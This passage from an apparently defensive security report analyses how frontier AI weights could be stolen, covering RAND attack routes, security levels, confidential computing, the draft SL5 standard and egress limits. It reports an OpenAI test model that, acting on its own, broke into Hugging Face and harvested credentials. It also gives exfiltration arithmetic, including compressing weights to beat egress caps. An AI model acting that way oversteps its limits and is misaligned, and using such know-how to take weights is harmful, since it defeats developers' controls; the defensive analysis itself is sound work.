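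The French developer Mistral was one victim. Mistral (2026) traced the problem to one developer's device and said the attack had not affected its wider infrastructure, but the worm published infected versions of Mistral's packages, which stayed online for a few hours. TeamPCP later offered to sell 450 of the company's code repositories for about $25,000, according to TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online*. The files held code for training, testing and delivering models, and totaled about 5 gigabytes, far too little to include a model the size of the running example's. Sophos reports that the group also copied about 3,800 internal repositories from GitHub, where many software companies keep their code. Even a developer with excellent security depends on such services.

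Vendors are exposed too. In April, Mercor, which recruits experts to produce training data for Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, confirmed a breach that may have exposed sensitive data (Nolan, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, 2026). The attackers got in through a poisoned version of LiteLLM, an open-source package. The stolen material may have included the methods AI companies use to train their models, and Meta suspended its work with Mercor (The Next Web, *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk*, 2026).

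The Mercor breach then helped outsiders use Claude Mythos, the Anthropic model with advanced cybersecurity skills. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that a member of a private online forum worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. The group combined that person's credentials with details from the Mercor breach to find the model on the day Anthropic announced its limited release. Fortune (2026) reports that these details concerned Anthropic's past practices, which let the group guess where the model was. Anthropic said it had no indication that the activity went beyond the vendor's environment.

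These outsiders used Mythos, but nobody has reported that they copied its weights. By the definition used here, this was unauthorised use, not theft. It still matters for the supply-chain line because a leak at one vendor made it easier to get in through another, and neither vendor needed to hold the weights.

Prime Intellect, which runs openly available models for customers, disclosed that in November an attacker had replaced one of its DeepSeek models with an altered copy that refused almost nothing. *Hackers Quietly Swapped a Hosted DeepSeek Model for 53 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the replacement scored the same as the original on two tests of ability, so checking the model's performance would not have revealed the swap. These weights were already public, but an attacker who can replace the file that a server loads can often read it too, which could lead to theft if the weights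 are secret.

In most of these incidents the attackers took credentials, source code or information about working methods. Developers may guard their weights better than the rest of their systems, or the attackers may not have been looking for weights. A program that spreads automatically, for example, takes whatever passwords it finds. The public accounts don't show which explanation is right.

### RAND's routes and scores

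The cases above involve only a few of the possible routes. Nevo and colleagues list 38 in nine categories. The right-hand column shows where each category would mainly go in the diagram for the running example.

| RAND's category | Routes | Main threat line |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | State intrusion |
| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | State intrusion |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | State intrusion |
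| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | State intrusion or insider |
| Attacks specific to AI | 5 | State intrusion or supply chain |
| Unusual access to data or networks, such as eavesdropping | 3 | State intrusion |
| Unauthorised physical access | 7 | State intrusion |
| Supply-chain attacks | 3 | Supply chain |
| Human intelligence, such as bribery | 5 | Insider |

Distillation, one of the five AI-specific routes, has its own bow-tie, which leaves 37 routes for this one. Criminals can also use many of the routes on the line for state attackers. The analyst can put criminals on that line at a lower class of attack, provided they face the same barriers.

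RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. They included a route if they found evidence that it had worked, if most of the experts who commented on it thought it was new but likely, or if several experts said that cases existed but were not public. With the experts' help, they then scored how likely each class of attacker would be to succeed with each route. The scores run from 1 to 5 in bands of 20 percentage points, so 1 means a chance of up to 20 percent and 5 means more than 80 percent.

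| Route | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social engineering (tricking staff) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Finding and using an unknown software flaw | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Finding an extra, less secure copy of the data | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Outside code that the developer builds into its software | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Vendors with access to information | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
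| Bribes and cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Getting an agent hired | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Reaching a network with no outside connection | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Military takeover | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The number of routes with a score of 4 or 5 rises from none for OC1 to 2 for OC2, 13 for OC3, 18 for OC4 and 29 for OC5. The two largest increases, from OC2 to OC3 and from OC4 to OC5, occur where the budget grows a hundredfold. The score for bribery rises from 1 at OC2 to 4 at OC3, so a developer that worries about organised crime needs a programme to counter insider threats even if no state is interested in its weights.

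The scores also show which routes only states are likely to manage. RAND's text gives a count of eight routes that are probably infeasible up to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5. Its table contains nine, and its summary mentions about a dozen that are infeasible for nonstate actors. The discrepancy matters little in practice, but anyone who reuses the count should check the table.

### Why a score is not a failure probability

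These scores shouldn't be used as barrier failure probabilities in the bow-tie, because they don't measure the chance that a particular barrier fails when an attack reaches it.

The scores are for attacks on an average technology company with only basic, widely available security, roughly SL1. If a route consists of defeating a particular defence, such as tamper-resistant hardware, the experts assumed that the company had it. Apart from such defences, the target was much less secure than a frontier developer should be. Each score also combines the chance that a weakness exists, the attacker's ability to exploit it, and the attacker's willingness to accept the cost and risk. If fear of retaliation deterred a state from using a route, the score would fall even though the barriers were no stronger.

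An attack also counts as a success if it directly helps the attacker towards the weights, even if the attacker never gets them. Suppose an OC3 group plants code in a package (score 4), uses the stolen credentials to widen its access (score 5), and finds a poorly protected copy of the weights (score 3). If the steps are independent and each has the probability in the middle of its band, the chance that all three succeed is

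0.7 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.315.

The group still has to get a terabyte out of the data centre, and none of the 38 routes specifically covers that step.

Repeated attempts improve an attacker's chance of success. Each score applies to a single operation, and even a score of 1 allows up to a 20 percent chance of success. At 10 percent per attempt, an attacker who makes ten independent attempts has a 65 percent chance of succeeding at least once. An attacker who can choose among several routes also has a better chance than any one score indicates.

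The scores are rounded summaries of expert opinion. The experts' opinions were close on ordinary digital attacks and on OC1 to OC3, but varied widely on supply chains, physical access and human intelligence, and on the two state classes. The rows that matter most for two of the three main threat lines are therefore among the least certain.

A single case, such as the Mythos incident, can do little to correct RAND's scores. RAND gave OC1 and OC2 attackers a score of 1 for attacks through vendors with access to information, yet a group from an online forum got in through a vendor. One success among an unknown number of attempts is compatible with that score, which allows a chance of success of up to 20 percent. The group also had a member working for the vendor, an advantage that RAND's OC1 and OC2 attackers lack.

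The scores can help the analyst decide which threats to include in the diagram. RAND used them this way when it designed its security levels, requiring the defence for each class to address every route that scored above 1 for that class. The failure probabilities have to come from tests of the developer's own barriers.

### The public record

The leaks in RAND's count are Meta's LLaMA in March 2023 and, arguably, a Mistral model in January 2024. Meta had shared LLaMA with approved researchers, and somebody posted the weights online about a week after Meta announced the model. Mistral's chief executive said an employee of an early customer had leaked an older model. Both leaks started with someone who had received the weights legitimately.

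Model weights have leaked, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed theft as of December 2025, and none of the companies in the 2026 incidents described above has reported one.

The lack of publicly known thefts is weak evidence that thefts are rare. Many of the national security experts whom Nevo and colleagues interviewed said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Most advanced intrusions last for years before anyone discovers them, so a theft in 2026 might not be discovered until 2029. The victim may also prefer not to disclose it.

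A simple calculation shows how much this matters. If thieves steal weights from each developer at an average rate of *r* times a year, and a share *d* of thefts becomes public, the probability of seeing no public theft in *N* developer-years is

*e*^(−*r* × *d* × *N*).

With five developers over three years, *N* is 15. If one theft in ten becomes public and thieves succeed once every two years at each developer, the chance of seeing no public thefts is 47 percent. If they succeed once a century at each developer, the chance is 98.5 percent. The first rate is fifty times the second, yet a record with no public thefts is only about twice as likely under the second. If every theft became public, it would be more than 1,500 times as likely. How strongly such a record supports the lower rate therefore depends mainly on *d*, the share of thefts that become public, which nobody knows.

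The share of thefts that becomes public also depends on what the thief does with the weights. A thief who publishes them reveals the theft, while a state that uses them quietly may never reveal it. The absence of reports is therefore decent evidence that thieves have not been publishing frontier weights, but weak evidence against secret use by states. An analyst who estimates the frequency of theft from public reports should do so separately for each kind of thief, and should not enter zero for any of them.

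### How AI tools raise attackers' capacity

RAND measured attackers by their people, time and money, but AI agents can now do some of the work that used to take people. In July 2026 an agent broke into Hugging Face. The Indian Express' *Hugging Face confirms data breach by AI agent* describes how, over one weekend, the agent ran malicious code on the company's servers, collected service credentials and moved on to other internal systems. The log of its actions contained more than 17,000 events. The agent also gained access to internal datasets, but Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with its public models.

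The number of events measures the attacker's speed but not its skill, since many of the events may have been failed or pointless attempts. A barrier that relies on an engineer reading an alert on Monday morning is much weaker against an attacker that works this fast on a Saturday. Hugging Face's detection system spotted the attack after an AI model analysed the server logs, so defenders can gain speed too.

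CBS News' *CEO of AI firm Hugging Face calls last month's hack by OpenAI* reports that the agent was a model OpenAI was testing and that it had acted on its own. The analyst should therefore also list the model itself as a possible actor.

Criminals use such tools deliberately. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* (Markovic, 2026) describes an agent that attackers built to take over poorly protected AI models and use them to steal credentials and mine cryptocurrency. The victims pay for the computing power, so attackers can do more with a small budget than RAND's figures suggest. The most capable models may give attackers skill as well as labour. Anthropic has described Mythos as better than all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws, though this is a developer's claim about its own product.

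AI agents probably help the lower classes of attacker more than the higher ones. A lone professional at OC2 lacks labour and expertise, and agents can supply some of both. Beyond labour and expertise, a state agency has legal cover, intercepted communications and people who can enter a building, none of which an agent running on a rented server can provide.

RAND's scores date from 2024, so the analyst should check what happens if an attacker performs one class better than its budget implies. For an OC2 attacker, this means using the OC3 scores. The scores for exploiting an unknown software flaw and for planting code in the developer's software both rise from 2 to 4, and the number of routes scoring at least 4 rises from 2 to 13. Thirteen is an upper estimate, because some of those routes, such as bribery, depend on money or personal contact. The analyst should first rescore the seven routes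 that RAND marked as likely to change very rapidly, which are social engineering, password cracking and the five attacks specific to AI.

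## Turning security levels into preventive barriers

### What each level adds

RAND's security levels are a natural starting point for the left-hand side of the diagram, because RAND lists the controls its experts considered the minimum for each class of attacker. The lists are cumulative, so a developer at SL3 also has all the controls from SL1 and SL2.

| Level | Meant to stop | Main additions for the weights |
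|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access for some groups of employees only, a log of who opened the weights, basic encryption |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Weights on servers and never on laptops, physical security keys for logging in, searches for stray copies, a break-in test by outside experts |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | A few centrally managed copies, interfaces that make copying hard, approval by two people, regular screening of staff |
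| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | Physically separate storage, confidential computing, purpose-built hardware at every outside connection |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network or sealed devices that never output the weights, and a rule that nobody works with the system alone |

For the running example, the step from SL2 to SL3 matters most. At SL2, the whole development team can have access to the weights. RAND leaves insiders out of the threats that this level addresses, although it calls them one of the biggest risks for such a system. A developer at SL2 therefore has very little protection on the insider line. At SL4, RAND stops relying on software and general-purpose hardware at critical points, because a state may know of dozens of unreported software flaws.

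A security level applies to a place that holds the weights, and one company can have several. RAND considered five: training, research, internal use, the public service, and the premises of another organisation that runs the model. If the developer protects its public service at SL3 while researchers work on a full copy at SL2, a thief will target the research copy. A developer's claim to be at SL3 is therefore incomplete unless it says where. RAND also warns that extra spending against one kind of attack doesn't make up for a gap against another. It offers its lists as benchmarks, not a compliance standard, so a developer may reach the same result by different means.

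### Why a list of controls is not a set of barriers

RAND's lists contain well over a hundred controls up to SL4, whereas Johnson and colleagues expected one to five barriers on each threat line. The numbers differ so much because most controls can't stop a theft. A preventive barrier must be able to stop an attack that reaches it along a particular threat line. Training, policies and audits keep barriers working, as a sealed battery keeps a smoke alarm working, so they belong on the diagram as degradation controls.

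To sort a control, the analyst can ask whether it would block the thief at the moment of the attempt. An interface that cannot output the weights would do this. Security training supports another control, the login, because it may stop an engineer from giving away a password. Some controls neither block the thief nor support a control that does, but make the threat rarer. Here are six controls from SL3 and six from SL4, sorted for the running example.

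| Control | Level | Place in the diagram |
|---|---|---|
| Staff can use the weights only through an interface that resists copying | SL3 | Barrier |
| Two people approve every change to sensitive code | SL3 | Barrier |
| Software flags unusual traffic | SL3 | Barrier only if something cuts the connection in time |
| Staff learn to recognise phishing | SL3 | Degradation control for logins |
| The developer screens people with access every six months | SL3 | Makes the insider threat rarer |
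| The security team keeps a register of risks | SL3 | None: it is a record for managers |
| Confidential computing | SL4 | Barrier |
| Purpose-built hardware handles all outside connections | SL4 | Barrier |
| Machines run only programs on an approved list | SL4 | Barrier |
| Changes to the interface code wait at least 24 hours for approval | SL4 | Degradation control for approval by two people |
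| Hardware prevents anyone from editing the logs | SL4 | Degradation control for monitoring |
| The developer vets its investors | SL4 | Degradation control for any barrier that owners might press managers to relax |

Five of the twelve are barriers outright. Sorting them takes some thought because the same software may be a barrier at one company and not at another. For example, the traffic alert can stop a theft if it closes the connection automatically, but if it sends an email that somebody reads the next morning, the weights may already be gone.

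The 24-hour wait makes approval by two people harder to defeat. RAND includes it so that an attacker who controls several employees' computers can't propose a change and approve it overnight, before anyone else has seen it. The wait isn't a barrier by itself, because delaying a malicious change only postpones the theft.

A control can still be useful after it is moved off the main line. RAND cites a US Department of Defense review of employees convicted of taking data. In almost 40 percent of the cases, somebody had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest. This supports teaching staff what to report and making reporting easy, but it doesn't justify drawing "colleagues notice" as a barrier, because the review doesn't show that anyone noticed in most of the cases.

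### Who can use the weights, and how

Apart from the limits on outgoing data, six kinds of barrier contribute most to preventing theft. The table gives a judgement of how well each works against the three threat lines of the running example: the state that takes control of the servers, the engineer who misuses a legitimate job, and the criminals who steal passwords and keys through infected software.

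| Barrier | State intrusion | Insider | Supply-chain compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short access list and few copies | Partly | No | Partly |
| Narrow interface | Partly | Mostly | Mostly |
| Approval by several people | Partly | Mostly | Mostly |
| Confidential computing | Mostly | Partly | Partly |
| Network isolation | Mostly | No | Partly |
| Control of suppliers | Partly | No | Mostly |

The access list is the simplest barrier. At SL3, RAND allows up to 100 people to run their own programs on the weights with limited output, up to 50 to work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and up to 20 to make copies. People have to renew their permissions when they expire. The list keeps out everyone else, including criminals who have stolen the password of an employee without access. It doesn't stop the engineer in the running example, who is on the list.

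A shorter access list still reduces insider risk, but by lowering the rate *R* at which the threat arises, not the failure probability of any barrier. Suppose each person with access has a one in a thousand chance of attempting a theft in a given year. With 500 people on the list, there is an attempt every two years on average, and with 20 people, every fifty years. An analyst who lowers *R* for the short list and also credits the list as a barrier against insiders counts the same benefit twice.

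Keeping fewer copies also helps, because threat lines start at every place that holds the weights. At SL2 there may be untracked copies, and the developer has to search its network for them. At SL3 researchers can't make another copy, and each new full copy requires approval from several people, including a senior executive such as the head of information security.

A narrow interface lets people use the weights without reading them. The public service takes text and returns text. Researchers who adjust the model need more, and RAND suggests giving them two functions. The first takes the numbers that represent an input and returns the output of the model's final layer. The second takes the gradients for the final layer and returns the gradients for the input. Gradients measure how the model's error changes when a number changes. Researchers can do a good deal of training with these two functions,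 neither of which returns a weight.

Such an interface is easy to get wrong. A function that returns a single weight by its position could expose the whole model. If an engineer could call it a million times a second, it would return all one trillion weights in the running example in under twelve days. RAND gives another example, a function that runs the model with any measure of error the user chooses. An engineer could work out the weights from its results. The security team therefore has to consider what a function reveals over many calls as well as in one.

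Some research can't be done through any interface of this kind. RAND would instead let researchers run any code they like on a server with an egress limit, or work freely on machines without outside connections, in a room where guards make sure no storage devices come in or out. Many existing methods meet none of these conditions. Popular tools for debugging and for interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, give users full access to the weights.

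On the insider line, a narrow interface changes the threat itself. The diagram no longer lists "the weights file" under access gained, because the engineer's job no longer provides the file. Criminals with the engineer's password get no further than the engineer would. But a state intruder who controls the server can bypass the interface and read the weights from the machine's memory, which confidential computing is meant to prevent.

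The interface's security also depends on the people who can change its code, so SL3 requires at least two people to approve each change to sensitive code. RAND stresses that there must be no way round this, such as a command that forces a change through or direct access to the underlying files. The barrier stops a lone insider or a thief with one employee's credentials, but it fails if two insiders cooperate or an attacker controls two accounts. In the attack on OpenAI in May, the malicious program infected two employees' devices. If those two could have approved each other's changes to the interface, one infected package might have defeated the barrier. Physical security keys make accounts harder to take over, because a thief who copies a password doesn't get the key. The barrier also weakens when approvers stop reading what they approve, and the diagram should include this as a degradation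 factor.

### Confidential computing

Ordinary encryption protects a file in storage and while crossing a network, but a computer normally has to decrypt data before calculating with it. The weights of a model that serves customers all day would therefore be exposed to anyone in control of the server. Confidential computing does the calculation inside a trusted execution environment, a part of the chip that the rest of the machine cannot read.

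In the running example, it would work as follows. The chip checks that the developer has audited and signed the program it is about to run. It then produces a proof, signed with a key built into the chip, that it is genuine and running that program, a step called attestation. The developer's storage system sends the weights only after checking the proof, and encrypts them so that nothing outside the protected area can read them. The program decrypts them there, runs the model and sends out the answer. RAND adds that the key must never leave the protected area, that the approved program must have no way to output the weights, and that the hardware must resist physical attack.

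With confidential computing, a state that has taken over the server's operating system would get only encrypted data, as would a cloud company's administrators or malicious software on the server. Confidential computing therefore complements the narrow interface, which fails against these attackers. It doesn't stop an insider who can get a harmful program signed, nor does it protect the weights if somebody has tampered with the chip during manufacture.

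Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, warn of composition attacks, in which an intruder combines small, individually approved operations into a sequence that leaks data. They say current products have no mechanism to prevent this, and mention two possible remedies: chips that accept operations only in an approved order, and larger fixed blocks of operations that the developer has checked as a whole.

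Current chips also fall short of RAND's condition on physical attack. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) explains that on NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell chips, the large memory next to the processor holds the weights unencrypted. The chip controls who may read that memory, but someone who attaches a probe to it may be able to bypass that control. Thiergart and colleagues add that Blackwell relies on the server's main processor for part of its protection, and that makers of commercial chips exclude physical attacks from the threats they promise to resist. An analyst should therefore count today's products as a barrier to remote intrusion but not to physical attack.

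In 2024 RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the next step for protecting weights, but RAND described it as not yet ready for production. It has since moved closer to production. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) report in *AI Security Priorities* that the major cloud companies and chip makers now sell it, and that Microsoft with OpenAI and Amazon with Anthropic are working to bring it into their services. They still describe the gap between demonstrations and production systems as substantial. Jain and colleagues estimate that it adds a delay of roughly 10 to 20 percent and write that most models run without it. Most work so far has focused on running finished models, although training systems hold checkpoints that are just as valuable. In the running example, the developer could have this barrier on its public service but not on the machines training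 its next model.

### Isolation and suppliers

Network isolation removes the route a remote intruder needs. At SL4 the weights sit in a separate setup with a small number of known connections. Each connection passes through simple hardware that accepts requests to the model and cannot run other programs. Staff remove cameras, speakers and wireless parts from the machines and block their USB ports. At SL5 the weights have no outside connection unless the developer needs them to serve users.

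That exception covers the copies that earn the developer's income, so isolation is easiest in training and research, where there are no customers. Isolation works well against a state's routine operations but less well against its best ones. RAND's experts gave the most capable states a 60 to 80 percent chance of reaching a network with no outside connection, compared with 20 to 40 percent for a standard state operation. These scores come closer to measuring a barrier than most of RAND's others, because the experts assumed that the target had the defence in question. Isolation does not stop an engineer who works inside the isolated room. Infected software can also arrive with an update, though the criminals behind it would struggle to send it commands or get data back.

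Supplier controls are meant to stop attackers from reaching the weights through a supplier. At SL3, the developer keeps an inventory of all its software, and any supplier whose staff or code could reach sensitive material must be as secure as the developer. At SL4, machines run only programs that have passed a thorough review. RAND doubts that popular machine-learning software would pass, because it depends on so many other packages, and says that securing or replacing it would take a very large effort. Hardware reviews are especially lacking for network cards and the chips that run the models.

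Under SL4, software should also meet level 3 of SLSA, a specification for proving how a program was built. The proof doesn't cover the other packages a program depends on or show that the source code is harmless, so a supplier's own malicious code could pass if it was built in the proper way.

Supplier control can also conflict with prompt updating. SL3 requires staff to install critical security updates on their own devices within two days, because attackers exploit known flaws quickly. But the Mini Shai-Hulud attack spread through new versions of common packages, so the companies that updated fastest were among the most exposed. A developer can install urgent fixes immediately and hold back other new versions for a few days, in the hope that someone else finds any problem first. The diagram should show which policy applies to which machines.

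### Dedicated hardware and scrambled memory

The barriers so far adapt general-purpose machines. A more radical proposal is a device that can use the weights but has no function for releasing them. RAND based its version on hardware security modules, the sealed devices that banks and internet companies use to guard their most important keys. The device would keep the weights themselves, not just a key to them, inside a tamper-resistant case. Its circuits would restrict it to answering requests and doing limited further training.

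Such a device would be a strong barrier on all three lines, since no employee or group of employees could ever read the weights. It would not stop misuse through the functions it offers, and the developer would depend heavily on whoever made it. RAND knew of no working example in 2024. A frontier model runs across many chips, so the devices would have to exchange data very quickly. RAND did not resolve how they could pass weights to one another without creating a way to steal them. RAND also mistakenly asks for a case that meets Security Level 6 of the American standard FIPS 140-3, which has only four levels.

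A tamper-proof module for weights is still a proposal. Gekker and colleagues consulted more than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts, who ranked it eighth in importance among priorities for AI security and confidential computing fourth. The ranking is based on importance, so it isn't evidence that anyone can build the module soon.

Thiergart and colleagues take a middle course and ask chip makers to strengthen the accelerators, the specialised chips that run AI models. An accelerator would control its own memory and block access from the rest of the server, even by someone with full administrator rights. It would check the signature on every program, encrypt everything it sends to other accelerators, and detect tampering, possibly erasing its data in response. They cite Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design that does not need to trust the server's main processor, as evidence that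 the approach is promising.

Jain and colleagues want protection that works on existing hardware. They point out that the software that runs models stores the weights in memory in large, orderly blocks and reads them in a predictable sequence. A thief who records the raw contents of memory, or the traffic between the server and its accelerators, can use these patterns to reconstruct the model. In earlier research, the Hermes attack reconstructed a neural network without loss from that traffic alone.

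CloakLM, a system by Jain and colleagues, scatters the weights across memory, shuffles them within and between the model's layers, and reduces the spare capacity on the connection that a thief could use. The legitimate software keeps a map so that it can find the weights. The researchers report that in tests with LLaMA and Qwen, the models ran at close to normal speed and the system strongly resisted the attacks they tried.

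This barrier is narrow. The pieces in memory are still unencrypted, and Jain and colleagues say they aim to make theft more expensive, not to guarantee secrecy. Their threat model also excludes an attacker who controls the server's operating system and can read the map. The state intruder in the running example is such an attacker, so CloakLM would not block that line as drawn. It would help against a technician who taps a cable, or another customer in a shared data centre. If those threats matter to the developer, they need their own entries.

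### The SL5 standard

In 2024 RAND wrote that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible". It saw no way for products on the market and normal industry practice to protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state, and it thought a developer would probably need help from national security agencies. Some of the necessary equipment did not exist, and RAND's list of requirements was a rough outline.

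Thiergart and colleagues have begun to add detail to that sketch in a standard written for the SL5 Task Force. The task force is a non-profit founded in March 2025, and its members include security engineers from frontier developers, government specialists and data centre operators. The first version of the standard, a preliminary draft numbered 0.1 and dated March 2026, adds requirements to NIST SP 800-53, the US government's general catalogue of security controls, which many high-security organisations already use.

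The draft deliberately covers only measures that take years to prepare. The task force wants developers to have the option of reaching SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. A developer can't quickly add shielded walls to a finished data centre, and buyers who want security features in a chip have to request them while engineers are still planning it. A programme for vetting staff also takes a long time to build. The draft leaves out many ordinary controls that SL5 would still need, such as password rules, which a company can change in a week, so a developer that met every line of the draft would not yet be at SL5.

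Under the draft, the weights in the running example would sit in a "weight enclave", a group of machines in one building. The enclave would be part of a larger network with no connection to the outside world. Only code that the developer had tested and signed could run in the enclave, and nobody could develop code there. Experiments that don't need direct access to the weights would run on the larger network, where the rules are looser. A physical limit would restrict how much data could leave the enclave, and larger transfers would have to travel on encrypted storage devices.

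The building would follow the American rules for rooms that hold secret intelligence, with double doors that admit people one at a time and generally no windows. Racks in the enclave would need shielding that weakens radio signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion, because eavesdroppers can extract information from the signals that electronics give off. Only staff with the highest of five clearance levels could enter without an escort, and at least two of them would have to be present. Links between buildings would pass through two encryption devices from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one product would not expose the traffic.

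Most of these are barriers in the strict sense, because they physically prevent something. But staff vetting makes malicious insiders rarer, and supplier assessments mainly keep other barriers working.

The draft's isolated network supports training, research and internal use, but customers can't reach it, which is a significant limit for any developer that sells access to its model. Thiergart and colleagues have in mind a developer that is close to automating its own AI research, and whose best models are worth more inside the company than on sale. If the developer in the running example also offered the model to the public, the public copy would be outside the isolated network and need its own threat lines and barriers. The developer also decides which models the standard covers.

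Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge several unsolved problems. They doubt that a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help. They don't know whether long-distance links can withstand attacks by a state, or whether anyone can reliably detect material planted in training data to manipulate a model. They would have a company's own security chief certify its buildings, but list as an open question whether this gives real assurance. They also doubt that chips with the required features will be available in time.

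Since 2024, SL5 has gained a partial specification and a target date, and confidential computing has come onto the market, but the obstacles RAND identified mostly remain. Thiergart and colleagues cite OpenAI's expectation of automated researchers by 2028, so the models that most need this protection could arrive before the protection is ready.

### Commitments and verified practice

Several developers have published policies that tie stronger security to more capable models. These policies often define a security level by the attackers it should keep out. RAND found in 2024 that the policies did not yet contain concrete plans for security measures, and it offered its own levels partly to fill that gap. A level defined only by the attackers it should withstand sets a goal but doesn't give the analyst a specific barrier to draw.

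AI developers' public statements about confidential computing differ in how much they commit the company to. According to Gekker and colleagues, OpenAI has called for extending the technology to AI accelerators, Anthropic has published a joint white paper on systems that use it, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework specifies it for the highest-risk models. They conclude that leading developers agree the technology is essential. That may be right, but of the three statements only the framework commits a company to anything, and only once the company judges that a model has reached the relevant level of risk. Gekker and colleagues are themselves cautious about what safety policies require for models at ASL-4 and above on Anthropic's scale of safety levels, writing that the stronger controls "possibly" include confidential computing.

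Contributing to a standard is even weaker evidence. Thiergart and colleagues thank OpenAI's security chief and Anthropic's deputy security chief for their contributions, but add that being listed doesn't imply endorsement of the whole document. These contributions don't mean that either company has adopted the standard.

It is harder to find out whether a measure is in place. Gekker and colleagues say that organisations and regulators still lack practical ways to verify whether companies comply with AI security standards, including RAND's levels. Three members of the team work for Irregular, which sells security assessments to frontier developers and would benefit if such checks became common. They disclose this, and RAND had independent reviewers look for bias. The claim is plausible anyway, because developers have good reason to keep the details of their defences secret.

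An analyst inside the company can look at the servers. An outsider has to work with claims of very different quality, and can mark each barrier on the diagram accordingly:

| Evidence | How to show the barrier |
|---|---|
| The company supports the idea in public | Leave it out |
| The company has promised it for future models | Dotted outline, with the condition that triggers it |
| The company says it is in place | Solid outline, marked as the company's own claim |
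| Outside experts have tested it where the weights are | Filled in, with the date and the places tested |

Only the last row provides evidence for estimating a failure probability. The places matter as much as the date because a measure may not have reached every machine, as happened at OpenAI in May.

### The cost to research, and the length of the access list

The experts RAND interviewed largely agreed on SL1 and SL2. They disagreed about details at SL3 and about fundamentals at SL4 and SL5. Some thought SL3 would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. The most controversial measures at the higher levels were those that would slow work down or change a company's culture.

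Some of these drawbacks are easy to estimate. If every change to the interface code has to wait 24 hours, ten changes that build on one another take at least ten days. SL3 calls for a security team of at least two dozen people or 5 percent of all staff, whichever is larger, which means 100 people at a company of 2,000. SL4 gives the security team a veto over product decisions, even commercially important ones. Nobody has a good estimate of the largest drawback, the research that doesn't happen because it has become too inconvenient. This would probably affect interpretability researchers more than most, since much of their work requires direct access to the weights.

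The experts disagreed most clearly about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted that the weights cannot be secure unless the company cuts that number drastically, perhaps to the low tens. Others replied that such a cut was unnecessary, impractical or not worthwhile. The first group has a strong point about insiders, because each additional person could steal the weights, be bribed or have their credentials stolen. The second group can answer that a company that shuts out most of its researchers may fall behind less careful rivals, which would then hold the weights most worth stealing.

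Defining "access" precisely resolves part of the disagreement. A researcher who can only send inputs through a narrow interface is far less dangerous than one who can copy the weights. RAND's limits reflect this distinction, allowing 100 people restricted use but only 20 to make copies, and RAND says that better interfaces ease the conflict between security and productivity. The draft SL5 standard applies the idea to whole networks by keeping fast, informal experiments outside the enclave. A developer could therefore keep the number of people who can copy the weights in the low tens and still let hundreds of researchers work with the model. This works only if the interface is as narrow as the developer believes. If the weights can leak through it, the analyst should count everyone who uses it among the people who can copy them, and recalculate the insider line with the larger number.

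## Limiting how fast weights can leave the data centre

A thief who can read the weights still has to get them out of the data centre. Sending them over a network means transferring a very large file. In the running example, the file is roughly the size of 170 million answers of 1,000 words each.

Because of this difference in size, an egress limit stretches a theft from minutes to days or months, which gives the security team time to find the thief. The limit and the monitoring belong on the diagram as one barrier, because the limit only delays the thief and monitoring alone may not detect the theft before the file is gone.

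The cap has to apply to the whole data centre. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* gives the example of a thief who controls 10,000 servers and takes a ten-thousandth of the weights from each. If the developer in the running example limited each of 1,000 servers to 1 megabit a second, the servers together could still send the whole file in just over two hours.

### Time and the chance of detection

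*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* offers a simple model of such a theft. The time *T* is the size of the file divided by the rate at which the thief can send it. If the developer has the same chance *p* of noticing the thief each day, the thief finishes unnoticed with probability

(1 − *p*)^*T*,

where *T* is in days. A terabyte is 8 trillion bits, so at 10 megabits a second the theft takes 800,000 seconds, or 9.3 days. With a 5 percent chance of detection each day, the thief succeeds 62 percent of the time.

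| Rate | Size of the copy | Time | Success if *p* is 5% | Success if *p* is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 megabits a second | 1 terabyte | 9.3 days | 62% | 99% |
| 1 megabit a second | 1 terabyte | 93 days | 0.9% | 91% |
| 1 megabit a second | 62.5 gigabytes (16 times smaller) | 5.8 days | 74% | 99% |

The 5 percent figure is an assumption for the running example. The paper uses 0.1 percent, on the grounds that attackers would adjust their activity to keep the figure low. At 0.1 percent, even a theft lasting three months usually succeeds, so a developer that tightens the limit without improving its monitoring gains little.

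The last row is a problem even with good monitoring, because a thief who makes the file 16 times smaller more than cancels the benefit of the slower rate. To bring the time back up to 93 days, the developer would have to lower the cap to 62.5 kilobits a second. The right cap therefore depends on the smallest copy that would still be useful to a thief.

### How small a useful copy can be

Developers often compress models to make them cheaper to run, but the compressed model has to work well immediately. A thief can accept more damage and repair it later with further training. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* tests how much difference this makes on two openly available models. It scores the repaired copies on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing gets about 25 percent.

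| Model | Bits per parameter | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
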